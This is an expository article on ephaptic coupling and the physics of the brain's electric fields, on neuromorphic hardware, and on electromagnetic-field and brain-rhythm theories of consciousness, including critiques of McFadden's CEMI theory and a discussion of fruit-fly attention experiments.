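# Ephaptic Coupling, Brain Electromagnetic Fields and Neuromorphic Hardware

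## Electric fields in brain tissue and circuits modelled on neurons

Ephaptic coupling is the effect of the electric field of one neuron, or of a population of neurons, on the membrane voltage of other neurons without synapses or gap junctions (the small channels that join some cells directly). Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, credit the term to Angelique Arvanitaki, who studied in the 1940s how activity in one axon affects another axon touching it. Synapses affect a neuron far more strongly, but every active neuron creates a field in the surrounding tissue, which is full of other neurons. Physiologists call the brain's own field endogenous to distinguish it from fields that an experimenter applies.

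Neuromorphic circuits are electronic hardware modelled on neurons and synapses. Their designers usually leave out the conductive fluid between the cells. Whether this matters depends on what the electric field in that fluid does in a brain and, for some theorists, on what conscious experience is.

### How membrane currents produce a field

When a synapse opens channels in a dendrite, positive ions flow from the extracellular fluid into the cell. Charge cannot accumulate inside, so an equal current leaves through other parts of the membrane and returns through the fluid to where the ions entered. Physiologists call the point of entry a sink and the point of exit a source. Because the fluid resists the return current, a voltage difference appears along its path. An electrode in the fluid records this extracellular potential, and the slow part of the recording, summed over many nearby cells,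 is called the local field potential (LFP). The spread of current, and so of voltage, through tissue in three dimensions is called volume conduction.

The size of the potential follows from geometry and Ohm's law. Suppose that a current I leaves a membrane at a single point and spreads equally in all directions. At a distance r it crosses a sphere of area 4πr², so the current density there is I/(4πr²). Dividing by the conductivity σ of the tissue gives the electric field, I/(4πσr²), and adding up that field from r out to infinity gives the potential:

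φ = I/(4πσr)

*LFPy*, a program for simulating extracellular potentials, builds on this formula and assumes that the medium conducts equally well everywhere and in every direction. A model of hippocampal rhythms, *Deciphering the Contribution of Oriens-Lacunosum/Moleculare (OLM) Cells to Intrinsic θ Rhythms*, sets σ to 0.3 siemens per metre (S/m). At that value, a current of 1 nanoampere produces a potential of about 5 microvolts and a field of about 0.1 volts per metre (V/m) at a distance of 50 micrometres.

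That result depends on an uncertain value for conductivity. Ruffini, Salvador and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, use 0.40 S/m for grey matter, while the tissue data that Wang, Peterchev and colleagues (2024) review in *Quasistatic approximation in neuromodulation* start at 0.09 S/m. The same 1 nA current would give about 4 microvolts with the higher value and 18 with the lower.

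A current source in a neuron also never occurs alone, because whatever current leaves a cell must also enter it. If a sink and a source of 1 nanoampere each lie half a millimetre apart along a dendrite, the potential close to either one is barely affected by the other. Five millimetres away, along the line of the dendrite, their potentials nearly cancel, leaving about 5 nanovolts, a tenth of what the source alone would produce. The potential of such a pair, called a dipole, falls with the square of distance, so a single cell's signal is soon lost in the noise.

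Large fields need many cells that are active at the same time and point in the same direction. Potentials add linearly, so if 10,000 cells each contribute 0.1 microvolts at some point and all of them rise and fall together, the total is 1 millivolt. If their timing is random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical total is nearer 10 microvolts, because a random sum grows only with the square root of the number of cells. The contributions of two synchronous cells also cancel if the cells point in opposite directions. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, largely avoid this cancellation. They are long, they stand side by side at right angles to the cortical surface, and neighbours often receive input together.

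Measured dipole moments give a rough estimate of the field this arrangement produces. Ruffini and colleagues cite measurements of 0.16 to 0.77 nanoampere-metres of dipole moment (current times the distance between sink and source) per square millimetre of human neocortex. The voltage difference across a wide, flat sheet of such cells is the dipole density divided by the conductivity, which at 0.40 S/m gives 0.4 to 1.9 millivolts. Pyramidal cells in the database of neuron models that Dahle, Einevoll and Ness (2026) used in *Cell-type dependence of effects from transcranial electric brain stimulation* are about a millimetre tall on average, so the field is 0.4 to 1.9 V/m. This estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because real cortex folds and active patches have edges.

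In *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation*, Liu, Vöröslakos and colleagues (2018) put the endogenous electric field in the neocortex at 1 to 2 V/m during slow oscillations. They give higher values for the hippocampus, where pyramidal cells are packed in a thin layer, with about 4 V/m during the theta rhythm and 5 to 15 V/m during sharp waves, which are brief bursts of synchronous activity.

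### Why the field is quasi-static

Unlike the current in a radio aerial, currents in the brain change too slowly to radiate appreciable electromagnetic waves. The brain's electric field is therefore quasi-static, meaning that the currents at each instant determine the field at that instant. Wang and colleagues separate four assumptions that modellers usually group under the term "quasi-static": waves and self-induction in the tissue are negligible; the tissue responds in proportion to the field; it is purely resistive, without capacitance; and its conductivity does not vary with frequency.

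The assumption about waves is very safe. It requires the wavelength in tissue to be much larger than the tissue, and Wang and colleagues put the wavelength on the order of 10 metres even at 100 kilohertz, far above any neural rhythm. At 100 hertz and a conductivity of 0.3 S/m, their formula gives nearly 600 metres. The weakest assumption is that capacitance can be ignored. In the standard tissue data, the capacitive current is about a tenth of the resistive current, so it changes the total by only about half a percent, but Wang and colleagues also cite a measurement in living tissue that found a much larger capacitive share.

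When a "brain wave" travels across the cortex, neurons in successive places become active one after another, and the field follows them. Brain waves are therefore not electromagnetic waves, which matters for any theory that gives the field a special role. Ruffini and colleagues mention slow neural waves that move at about 0.1 metres per second and seem to depend on endogenous fields to spread. Even in this case, that is the speed at which activity passes from cell to cell, not the speed at which the field propagates.

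The other consequence is that the field has no state of its own and vanishes when the currents stop. It can affect later activity only by changing the voltage across a membrane, which changes the currents that follow.

### What a field does to a membrane

An electric field along the length of a neuron pushes charge through the cell's interior until charge builds up at the ends. One end becomes depolarised (its inside is less negative, and so closer to firing) and the other hyperpolarised. The change in membrane voltage passes through zero somewhere between the ends. The cell body usually lies between them too, so its voltage changes only modestly.

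Papers report field strength in either volts per metre (V/m) or millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm), which are equal. Bikson, Inoue and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of uniform extracellular DC electric fields on excitability*, applied steady fields to slices of rat hippocampus and found that the voltage at the cell body shifted by an average of 0.12 millivolts per V/m, and that the relation was linear for small fields. Liu and colleagues give about 0.2 millivolts per V/m in their review, and Ruffini and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2. By these figures, a field of 3 V/m, which is well within the brain's own range, would shift the voltage at the cell body by 0.3 to 0.6 millivolts, whereas a resting neuron's voltage has to rise by about 20 millivolts before it fires.

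An endogenous field changes a neuron's membrane potential by only a fraction of a millivolt, which is too little to make a resting neuron fire. But it may slightly advance or delay a spike in a neuron that synaptic input has already brought close to threshold. Experiments on brain slices have looked for these shifts in timing.

Some parts of a neuron respond more strongly to an electric field than the cell body does. In computer models by Aberra and colleagues (*Multi-scale model of axonal and dendritic polarization by transcranial direct current stimulation*, 2023), a field of 1 V/m shifted the voltage at the cell bodies of large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex by at most 0.16 to 0.22 millivolts, depending on the cell's exact shape. At the tips of axons in layers 2 and 3, the shift was as much as 2 millivolts. Neurons release transmitter at axon tips, so judging the field negligible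 from the cell body alone may miss an effect there. These results come from models, however, and in the same models the cell bodies of some small interneurons in layer 1 shifted by only 0.003 millivolts.

A field's effect on a neuron depends on its direction as well as its strength. As a first approximation, Ruffini and colleagues take the voltage shift at the end of a long fibre to be λE cos θ, where E is the field strength, θ is the angle between field and fibre, and λ is a length that expresses how far voltage changes spread along the fibre. The predicted shift is zero when the field is perpendicular to the cell, and Bikson and colleagues found no shift at the cell body in such fields. Perpendicular fields still altered how the cells responded to incoming signals, probably because some of the incoming axons ran along the field.

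The field appears at once, but the membrane is a capacitor and takes time to charge, between 15 and 70 milliseconds in the measurements of Bikson and colleagues. Advocates of a large role for ephaptic coupling often stress its speed, and Hunt and MacIver, for instance, repeat an estimate that ephaptic effects travel up to 5,000 times faster than synaptic ones. That estimate describes how soon the field arrives, and the full shift in voltage takes much longer. Because the membrane charges slowly, fast rhythms have weaker effects. According to Liu and colleagues, a field that alternates 50 times a second shifts the voltage of the cell body about 70 percent less than a steady one.

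Dahle and colleagues explain the effects of field direction and frequency with a reciprocity theorem. In a neuron without active channels, the shift that a field causes at the cell body is proportional to the dipole the neuron would produce if current were injected there. Neurons whose shape lets them produce strong fields therefore also respond most to fields. A perfectly symmetric neuron produces no dipole, so its cell body does not respond. In a 1 V/m field, their example layer 5 pyramidal cell, which is long and asymmetric, shifts by about 0.2 millivolts at 1 hertz and by less than 0.01 millivolts at 1,000 hertz. At the higher frequency, currents cross the membrane so close to the cell body that the long dendrite has little effect, and the cell behaves as if it were symmetric. Averaged over the database, inhibitory neurons respond more than pyramidal cells above roughly 60 hertz.

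### Three kinds of neuromorphic chip

Neuromorphic chips differ in how much of the neuron they compute digitally. In a digital chip such as Intel's Loihi 2, each neuron's voltage is a binary number that the circuit updates step by step, and spikes travel between processing cores as digital messages. A mixed-signal chip combines analog neuron circuits with digital circuits that carry the spikes. In BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, the voltage on a physical capacitor represents the neuron's membrane voltage, and digital logic routes each spike to its targets. In a fully analog chip, the signals between neurons are also continuous voltages or currents. POLYN Technology makes fully analog chips that compute without spikes, using amplifiers as neurons and fixed resistors as connection weights.

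Ranking these by how closely they resemble the brain, with the analog chip at the top, is of little help for ephaptic coupling. A voltage on an analog chip varies smoothly, as a membrane's does, but the conductor that carries it is insulated, and engineers work hard to stop it from disturbing the conductor next door. Some designers have joined neighbouring nodes through a resistive grid, a network of resistors or transistors in which a signal spreads and fades with distance. Without such an addition, an analog neuron affects only the neurons it is wired to.

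### A test for field-level coupling

A chip would need field-level coupling, which has to meet four conditions: it acts through a shared physical medium, sums the activity of many elements, depends on their positions and feeds back on their behaviour.

1. The elements share a physical medium, so that one can affect another without a dedicated connection between the two.
2. The medium sums the activity of a population, and each element responds to the total.
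3. The effect depends on where the elements are, and moving one of them changes what it contributes and what it receives.
4. The summed signal feeds back on the elements that produced it and alters what they do next.

Brain tissue meets the first three by ordinary volume conduction. It meets the fourth weakly, through a shift in membrane voltage of 0.3 to 0.6 millivolts, which is only 2 or 3 percent of the distance from rest to threshold.

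Systems that meet only some of these criteria are common. A recording electrode in the cortex picks up a summed signal that depends on position, but it does not feed back on the cells. Many neuromorphic chips contain winner-take-all circuits, in which a group of neurons competes through one common wire. The wire sums their currents and feeds back on every neuron in the group, but its effect does not depend on distance, so the circuit does not meet the position criterion. An ordinary artificial synapse does not meet the first criterion, because it is a dedicated connection.

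The four conditions do not require electricity, so a medium that carried heat or ions could meet them, though the theories disagree on whether such a medium would be good enough. The conditions also set no minimum strength. A chip might meet all four with an effect so far below its own electrical noise that no neuron circuit ever behaves differently, so the size of the feedback needs to be measured as well as its presence.

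The test's implications for a mind depend on which of three views is right. Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness identify conscious experience with some part or pattern of the brain's electromagnetic field. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that large-scale dynamic patterns matter to experience. These are diffuse rhythms of electrical activity that span many neurons and are partly distinct from the neurons' individual spikes. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on a system's causal organisation, not its material, so anything with the same causal role as the field could replace it.

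## The view that consciousness is located in the brain's electromagnetic field

Most electromagnetic field theories of consciousness start from the binding problem, the question of how features that the brain processes separately come to form one experience. When a red ball rolls past, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to its colour, others to its shape and others to its movement. These neurons are in different places, yet the person sees one ball. In *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*, Jones (2013) also asks why colours and other sensations feel very different when the circuits that process them are much alike, and how any circuit yields a picture spread out in space.

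Neurons can combine features by sending signals to common targets. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, argues that this is not the kind of combination consciousness requires. His example is an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The output depends on both inputs, but a single bit cannot record the values of both, and the inputs may have changed by the time it appears. He concludes that no physical state contains the combined information at any single instant. McFadden thinks the same is true of a chain of neurons ending in a cell that fires when a person sees Jennifer Aniston's face. The cell's firing rate is a single number, and the cells that responded to her eyes and hair may already be responding to the next picture. He calls this way of combining information "integration in time".

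McFadden argues that a field integrates information in space. The potential at each point in the brain depends on all the currents flowing at that moment, so their combined effect exists physically and all at once. He concludes that the field is the only feasible physical basis for a unified experience.

### McFadden's CEMI theory

Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist at the University of Surrey, first outlined his conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory in a book in 2000. He accepts that neurons do most of the brain's work through synapses, but holds that this work is unconscious. In his theory, information becomes conscious only when it enters the brain's electromagnetic field strongly enough, which requires neurons to fire in synchrony. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (McFadden, 2025) illustrates this with three neurons. If they fire out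 of step, their fields cancel and the resulting action is unconscious, but if they fire together, their fields add up to a combined field that includes a contribution from all three.

The new contributions combine with each other and with the field already present. Because the field is quasi-static, the potentials simply add at each instant. McFadden describes this as constructive and destructive interference, terms that suggest travelling waves, and regards it as a form of analog computation.

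Neurons then respond to the total field. McFadden relies on the small voltage shifts of ephaptic coupling, which matter mainly in neurons already close to their firing threshold. He notes that the opening of a single ion channel may be enough to make such a neuron fire. The altered firing changes the field in turn, forming a loop. McFadden identifies consciousness with the information in the field as experienced from the inside, and free will with the field's influence on neurons. In his account the will is still caused, since every step in the loop has ordinary physical causes.

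McFadden uses the theory to explain why a person can whistle while cycling but cannot do long division while holding a conversation. He proposes that unconscious tasks run in separate circuits, whereas conscious tasks share a single field and interfere with one another. He also uses the theory to explain the effects of practice. While someone learns the piano, the field slightly influences the right neurons to fire together, which strengthens the synapses between them. On this account, once the synapses are strong enough, the skill no longer needs the field, and paying attention to it tends to spoil the performance.

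McFadden's main evidence is that synchrony accompanies awareness. He cites recordings from two early visual areas, V1 and V2, in monkeys trained to pull a lever when a red dot disappeared. Rhythms in the local field potential, mostly between 9 and 30 hertz, tracked whether the animal perceived the dot, but the firing of neurons did not. McFadden argues that a purely synaptic theory gives no reason why synchrony should matter. However, signals that arrive at a neuron together are known to depolarise it more than signals that arrive scattered. He replies that unconscious processing would benefit from this just as much. That is a fair objection to explaining consciousness by coincident signals, but it does not make the correlation evidence for the field. Synaptic currents largely generate the local field potential, so a rhythm that tracks perception may reflect signals arriving from elsewhere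 in the brain.

### Rival field theories

The neuroscientist Susan Pockett independently published a similar theory at about the same time as McFadden. She differs from him on what makes a field conscious and on whether a conscious field has any effects. For Pockett, the conscious part of the field is a particular shape. Conscious Entities' *Archive for December, 2012* (2012), a blog's account of her later work, describes this shape as a layer of negative charge at the top, followed by a positive layer, a neutral one and another positive one.

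This pattern fits the layered structure of the cortex. In Pockett's account, visual signals first pass through layer 4 of the primary visual cortex without producing awareness. Awareness arises when feedback from other areas returns to layer 1, at the cortical surface, and sets up strong local potentials. Pockett chose a spatial pattern partly for philosophical reasons. In *What are Conscious Sensations?*, Pockett (2023) argues that processes are abstractions, so calling consciousness a process makes it non-physical, whereas a distribution of charge is concrete.

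In Pockett's theory, neurons produce behaviour, and the conscious field accompanies it without causing it, a position called epiphenomenalism. Negligible ephaptic coupling would therefore not refute the theory. But the theory implies that people's reports of their experiences, which any test of it would have to use, are not caused by those experiences. Epiphenomenalism is also hard to reconcile with the physics. If a conscious experience is a pattern in the field, and the field slightly changes the voltage across nearby membranes, then the experience has at least a small effect.

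Colin Hales gives fields a much larger causal role. According to Hunt and MacIver, he holds that the brain consists of nested electromagnetic fields, ranging in scale from nanometres to the whole brain, and that fields at every scale contribute to consciousness. The editorial *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* summarises a broader proposal by Tam Hunt and Mostyn Jones that fields, from local to global, may be the primary seat of consciousness, while neurons and synapses are necessary but not sufficient. Hunt also co-wrote the historical review that presents both views favourably, and he credits Hales with shaping his understanding of fields.

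The brothers Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts work from scalp recordings. In their theory, operational architectonics, a temporary assembly of neurons generates a local field that stays roughly stable for about 100 to 900 milliseconds and corresponds to a simple experience. When the fields of several assemblies begin and end together, the simple experiences join into a more complex one. The brothers detect this joining by testing whether abrupt changes at different electrodes coincide more often than expected by chance. Their theory is therefore easier to connect to existing data than Hales's, but such coincidences show only that the underlying assemblies change together, not that the field joins them.

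### How well developed the theories are

Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, tried to find every field theory of consciousness. They searched 289 papers and a website listing more than 300 theories of consciousness, and used language models to look for any they had missed. They kept the 21 theories that treat a field as physically real, give it a central role and could in principle be expressed in terms of physics. These range from CEMI to Rupert Sheldrake's morphic fields, which are not part of accepted physics.

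They scored each theory from 0 to 5 on seven questions:

- What is the least that produces an experience?
- How do simple experiences combine into complex ones?
- What separates one experience from another?
- How does information cross that boundary?
- What determines the content of an experience?
- What can the conscious system do?
- What kind of moral agent might it be?

A score of 2 means a clear idea without a quantified mechanism. A 3 means a mechanism with some measurable quantities, and a 4 means an answer complete enough to apply directly to different humans and machines. A 5 requires robust experimental validation.

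No theory scored a 5. The highest mark, a 4, went to Pockett's account of how information becomes conscious, which specifies the charge pattern and a minimum signal power. CEMI received a 3 on three questions, a 2 on three others and a 0 on moral agency. Sixteen of the 21 theories scored at least one 3. Percy and colleagues stress that the marks measure detail, not credibility. They also report that no direct experimental test has validated any of the proposed mechanisms. Three of the four authors belong to the Qualia Research Institute and consider field theories promising.

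### A field that only adds

Theories that place thinking in the brain's electromagnetic field face a difficulty, because in tissue of constant conductivity each current adds its own potential to the total, independently of the others. If two neurons each contribute one unit when active, the total is 0, 1 or 2. Computing AND requires something that responds to 2 but not to 1, and addition alone cannot do that. Brain tissue is close enough to linear at the strength of the brain's own fields that this sharp threshold must come from cell membranes.

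McFadden's own design for a field-based AND gate illustrates the problem. Two oscillating dipoles serve as inputs, and their fields add where they overlap, but it is a receiver placed in the field that applies the AND rule.

McFadden's best reply is to treat transmitters, field and receivers as one system. When few neurons fire together, their field is too weak to recruit others. Past a certain number, the field recruits more neurons, which strengthen it further, and activity spreads suddenly. McFadden suggests that this feedback could explain why a faint stimulus enters awareness abruptly as its strength increases. The threshold would then be a property of the whole feedback loop. Addition is also a useful computation in itself, since weighted sums make up most of the arithmetic in an artificial neural network.

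This reply gives the field a possible role in the brain's computation, but it does not show that the field integrates information in a way that neurons cannot. A neuron's cell body also sums thousands of synaptic currents into one voltage at one moment. McFadden's complaint about the AND gate also applies to the field at any single point. A total of 1 could come from either neuron, so the sum no longer contains both inputs. He compares the field to Wi-Fi, which lets a phone download a film from anywhere in range, but the phone receives the film as a series of values over time. At a single instant, the separate contributions can be recovered only from the field's values at many points, so the information is again spread across space.

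Field theorists can reply that the whole pattern is still one thing because a field is one thing. This is a metaphysical argument rather than a neuroscientific one, and Percy and colleagues acknowledge that physicists have not settled whether fields are objects in their own right or emerge from something else, as ocean waves emerge from water. McFadden also argues from relativity that, in the frame of the photons making up the field, no space or time separates emission from absorption. However, relativity assigns no rest frame to light, and the brain's quasi-static field does not consist of light travelling between neurons.

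The psychologist William Uttal criticised McFadden's and other field theories in his book *Neural Theories of Mind* (2005). He thought the mind depends on the detailed interactions of very many neurons. A summed signal such as the electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded at the scalp, loses that detail. His criticism is strong against theories built on EEG, because many different arrangements of currents in the brain produce the same voltages at the scalp.

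This objection is weaker against the full field inside the tissue, where the potential obeys Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = −s/σ, and s is the net current entering the fluid per unit volume. Anyone who knew φ exactly at every point could calculate s at every point, so the complete field preserves the information in the currents. But the currents also determine the field, so the field contains no additional information, and any special importance it has must come from its physical form.

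### Where one subject ends

If the field's unity explains why an experience is unified, something must also explain why the experience has a boundary. The field's potential fades with distance but never reaches zero, and the fields of two people standing side by side overlap. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed statement of this problem, in 1998. They divide it into five questions: why experience has a sharp edge, why the subject is not some smaller part of the brain, why the subject is not a larger group such as a choir, why minds are private, and why a subject seems to persist through time.

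McFadden answers that a conscious field reaches only as far as synchronised networks keep it above the background noise. He estimates that the disturbance from one firing neuron extends only about 80 micrometres and takes in at most 200 or so other neurons. Patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, seem in some tests to have two separate streams of consciousness, although their brains still produce one continuous field. McFadden replies that the field is too weak to carry a pattern from one hemisphere to the other, so networks of synchronised neurons must relay it through the corpus callosum, which the operation cuts.

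The reply accounts for the patients but weakens the original argument. Areas that process colour, sound and speech lie centimetres apart. The field of a small dipole falls with the cube of distance, so at 5 centimetres it is a thousandth as strong as at 5 millimetres. If the regions of an intact brain belong to one experience only because axons keep them synchronized, then wiring binds them over long distances, which contradicts the original argument's premise that wiring cannot bind.

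Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for a boundary in the field's topology, meaning the features of its shape that stretching and bending don't change. They propose that some field structures close on themselves to form temporary pockets, and that each pocket is a subject. A closed structure has an inside and an outside regardless of the field's strength, so the edge would be sharp. The brain might contain many pockets, most of them brief, fragmentary experiences. A person would identify with the pocket that encloses activity from immediate memory, because each new pocket of that kind would contain a record of the previous one.

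The physical examples behind this proposal do not transfer easily to the brain. They include knotted beams of light and light trapped by internal reflection. Both involve waves much shorter than a brain, whereas an electromagnetic wave at 10 hertz would be more than a kilometre long even in brain tissue. The lines of a quasi-static electric field cannot form closed loops, because a charge pushed all the way round a loop would gain energy, and in such a field a charge's electrical energy depends only on its position. Magnetic field lines do form closed loops, but a loop does not enclose a volume. A surface of equal potential can enclose one, but electric field lines cross it.

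Gómez-Emilsson and Percy present their solution as a concept, conditional on fields solving the binding problem. To test it, they propose modelling the brain's field in detail, searching the model for closed pockets, and disrupting those pockets with targeted pulses. If the pockets are conscious subjects, disrupting one should make experience vanish briefly and return, whereas an ordinary disturbance would only change its content. The search might also help researchers choose between theories, since pockets micrometres across would favour a different theory than a single pocket spanning the brain.

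### Strong fields without rich experience

If consciousness is an electromagnetic field, a stronger field does not necessarily produce more of it. People do not have richer experiences inside a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, and many lose consciousness during epileptic seizures, when large populations of neurons fire together.

The objection about outside fields has a partial answer in physics. The head conducts electricity well enough that charge gathering at its surface cancels nearly all of any slowly changing electric field that reaches it through the air. An MRI scanner's main magnetic field passes through the head, but it is steady, so it induces no electric field in a head that keeps still. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids both limits by using a rapidly changing magnetic field, and it makes neurons fire. A typical TMS pulse induces around 100 V/m in the cortex,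 compared with the 1 to 2 V/m that Liu and colleagues give for slow oscillations there. McFadden describes TMS fields as similar in magnitude to the brain's own and counts their effects as support for his theory, but given this difference in strength, those effects are weak evidence of what the brain's own field can do.

McFadden's main answer is that an outside field can disrupt thoughts but not form them, because it has no structure related to what the person perceives or intends. During a seizure, the brain's field is strong but repetitive, so it encodes almost nothing about the world. He denies that toasters are conscious for similar reasons, since their fields don't encode complex information and can't communicate thoughts. *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* nevertheless interprets CEMI as a kind of panpsychism, in which even elementary particles have a limited and isolated consciousness.

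The appeal to information is reasonable, but it does not give the theory a measurable criterion. Neurons must be synchronised enough to produce a strong field and varied enough for the field to carry information. Percy and colleagues point out that CEMI does not specify how to measure the complexity it requires, and they list several measures that could give different results. Seizures also do not favour the field over the neurons as the location of consciousness, because neurons firing in lockstep carry little information too.

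Field strength poses a similar problem. For a field to count as conscious in McFadden's full sense, it must be able to influence neurons, and Percy and colleagues give the level for CEMI as 2 to 4 V/m. In Liu and colleagues' figures, the neocortical field is at or below the bottom of that range during slow oscillations, which are typical of deep sleep. The highest values they give, 5 to 15 V/m, come from hippocampal sharp waves, which occur mostly during sleep and quiet rest. The strongest fields therefore do not coincide with the richest experience. Membranes also respond weakly to fast rhythms, including the gamma rhythms above 30 hertz that McFadden often cites as signs of awareness. These findings do not refute the theory, because a very small effect on a neuron near its threshold could still matter.

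### Ordinary computers

McFadden writes that no computer that computes "solely through matter" will ever be conscious, however fast or complex it becomes. Engineers take care to prevent the components of a chip from disturbing one another through their fields, which removes the interaction that he thinks produces consciousness. He and Hales have both proposed hardware that would restore that interaction.

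On this view, even a perfect simulation of the brain would not make an ordinary computer conscious. The computer could calculate the brain's field at every point, but the field in its own circuits would have a quite different form. Percy and colleagues say that field theories generally have this consequence, because such theories attribute consciousness to a physical structure and not to the information processing that a program can reproduce. Pockett holds that a machine would need the right pattern of charge in space to be conscious, and that its ability to solve problems would be irrelevant.

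McFadden does not distinguish carefully enough between computing with matter and computing with fields. In the transistors of an ordinary processor, the electric field of one terminal controls the current between two others, so every logical step already depends on a field. But the chip lacks a field that many elements share and that alters their behaviour. Percy and colleagues suggest testing whether a machine's field affects any component that influences the machine's output, rather than looking for 2 to 4 V/m, a figure derived from human neurons. Under this test, a stray field that changed one transistor's behaviour once would count to some extent, so they recommend treating this kind of consciousness as a matter of degree unless someone can justify a minimum.

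McFadden also thinks that general intelligence depends on consciousness, so conventional computers will lack both. The claim about intelligence is easier to test. Percy and colleagues mention that in 2025, judges in five-minute conversations identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human more often than they did an actual person. Short conversations are a limited test, but if conventional machines come to match human general intelligence, McFadden would have to give up the link between intelligence and the field, though he could still maintain that the machines feel nothing.

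Some field theories exclude present-day computers less clearly. Lawrence Ward and Ramón Guevara locate experience in a field generated by the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, because that field expresses a model of the environment, the self and possible actions. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that a digital computer playing the board game Go with a camera and a robotic hand would meet a minimal version of this requirement. Its circuits inevitably generate fields, and those fields would vary with its model of the game.

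## The view that large-scale electrical rhythms matter to experience

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that nervous systems combine two kinds of activity. Neurons form a network by firing and exciting or inhibiting particular other neurons through synapses. Ions also move back and forth in rhythm across the membranes of very many cells, mostly in amounts too small to trigger a spike, and electrodes on the scalp can detect these diffuse rhythms. He conjectures that the combination is central to the biology of felt experience, a view he calls the neural dynamics of subjectivity (NDS).

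Godfrey-Smith (2024) argues in *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* that experience is characteristic of nervous systems that realise subjectivity through networks and large-scale patterns together. Subjectivity here means having a point of view, which evolution gave animals by building senses, actions and processing that links them. Rhythm alone is therefore not enough, although he is unsure how the two parts of his view fit together.

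The view requires the rhythms to be more than a large-scale description of network activity. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, says that they are. He holds that rhythms and spikes affect each other but are "partly distinct", though he says the physical basis of the rhythms is controversial. This matters because synaptic currents largely generate the local field potential, and synapses are part of the network. The more of a rhythm these currents account for, the less the rhythm adds as a second kind of activity.

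### Rhythms without a conscious field

Unlike McFadden, Godfrey-Smith does not place experience in the brain's electromagnetic field. His rhythms consist of ions crossing membranes, and the field accompanies them.

A rhythm can also influence spikes without ephaptic coupling. If a neuron's membrane voltage rises and falls by a few millivolts, an input that arrives near the peak may make the neuron fire when the same input near the trough would not. Neurons that share a rhythm become receptive at the same moments, and synapses or gap junctions can keep them synchronized. The endogenous field might also help, as one influence among several. Neither the 2023 talk nor the 2026 essay mentions ephaptic coupling.

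Evidence about the strength of ephaptic coupling therefore affects the two theories differently. If the coupling were negligible, McFadden's theory would lose the loop by which the conscious field acts on neurons, while NDS would be almost unchanged. Strong coupling would help NDS somewhat, because the diffuse patterns would then have an effect that no wiring diagram includes. Evidence that the rhythms have no influence of their own would threaten NDS more than negligible coupling would.

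Godfrey-Smith suggests that large-scale oscillations might organise and unify the interactions between cells, for instance by letting neurons in separate areas fire together. Late in the twentieth century, Rodolfo Llinás, Wolf Singer and others argued that fast gamma rhythms bind the colour and shape of an object in this way. Godfrey-Smith calls that hypothesis very controversial and adopts only its general principle.

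### Attention in fruit flies

Godfrey-Smith's main experimental evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory at the University of Queensland, which records from the brains of fruit flies. He puts a fly's brain at about 200,000 neurons. It has no cortex, so any link between rhythm and attention in flies cannot depend on the layout of a mammal's brain.

In 2003 van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan published an experiment in which a shape moved through a fly's field of view. As Godfrey-Smith describes it, they recorded a response in the beta range, at 20 to 30 hertz, and a slower one. Reward and the object's shape altered the beta response, but the illumination of the figure against its background did not. The reverse was true of the slower response. Only the beta response shrank when the fly entered a sleep-like state. The slow response thus tracked the light reaching the eye, and the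 beta response tracked something closer to the object's importance to the fly.

*Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features* (Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues, 2020) tested whether beta oscillations are tied to the particular object a fly attends to. According to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Fruit fly offers new insights into attention and sleep* (2020), the researchers tethered flies inside a wraparound screen and treated a fly's attempt to walk towards an object as a sign that it was attending to that object. Flies approached large objects and avoided small ones. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded the local field potential in the central complex, a part of the fly brain involved in navigation and decisions.

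The objects flickered at different rates. Neurons that respond to a flickering object tend to respond in time with it, so each rate appears as a separate peak in the recording and identifies its object. When a large and a small object competed, the large object's rate normally dominated. The researchers then paired the small object with activation of a reward circuit, using optogenetics, which switches on genetically modified neurons with light. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and attention strengthened the brain's response to whichever object had won.

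The beta oscillations were faster than the tags, but they locked in phase to the tag of the attended object. Two rhythms of different speeds can lock in this way if the peaks of the faster one always fall at the same points in the slower one's cycle. A 24-hertz rhythm, for example, could complete exactly four cycles for every flash of a 6-hertz light. Once the reward circuit had made the small object more interesting, the beta oscillations locked to that object's tag.

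Flicker could in principle produce some of this locking by itself. A brain's response to a 6-hertz light often includes weaker components at 12, 18 and 24 hertz, which are automatically in step with the light, and attention could strengthen them too. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the beta response appeared in the 2003 experiment without flicker tags. A 2021 review from the same laboratory, Van De Poll and van Swinderen's *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, also treats the oscillations as the brain's own and cites recordings in which they appeared briefly at the sight of something new.

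The same review describes the circuit that Grabowska and colleagues activated as an arousal system. Activating it may therefore have made the flies more alert, as well as making one object more attractive. General alertness does not explain why the beta oscillations favoured that object over the competing one, but it makes the cause of the shift less clear.

The researchers manipulated the circuit and not the oscillations, so beta rhythms may direct a fly's attention or may simply change when attention moves. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that altering the oscillations and seeing attention change would be more convincing.

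### Byproduct or housekeeping

Godfrey-Smith describes two ways to accept the findings without giving rhythms a role in experience. The first is that the rhythms are a byproduct. Neurons may oscillate simply because of how cells work, and oscillators that influence one another tend to synchronise, as pendulum clocks do. The rhythms would then speed up or slow down with the brain's more important activities. The second is that they have a function, such as keeping brain activity from getting out of control, but add nothing to what an animal thinks or feels.

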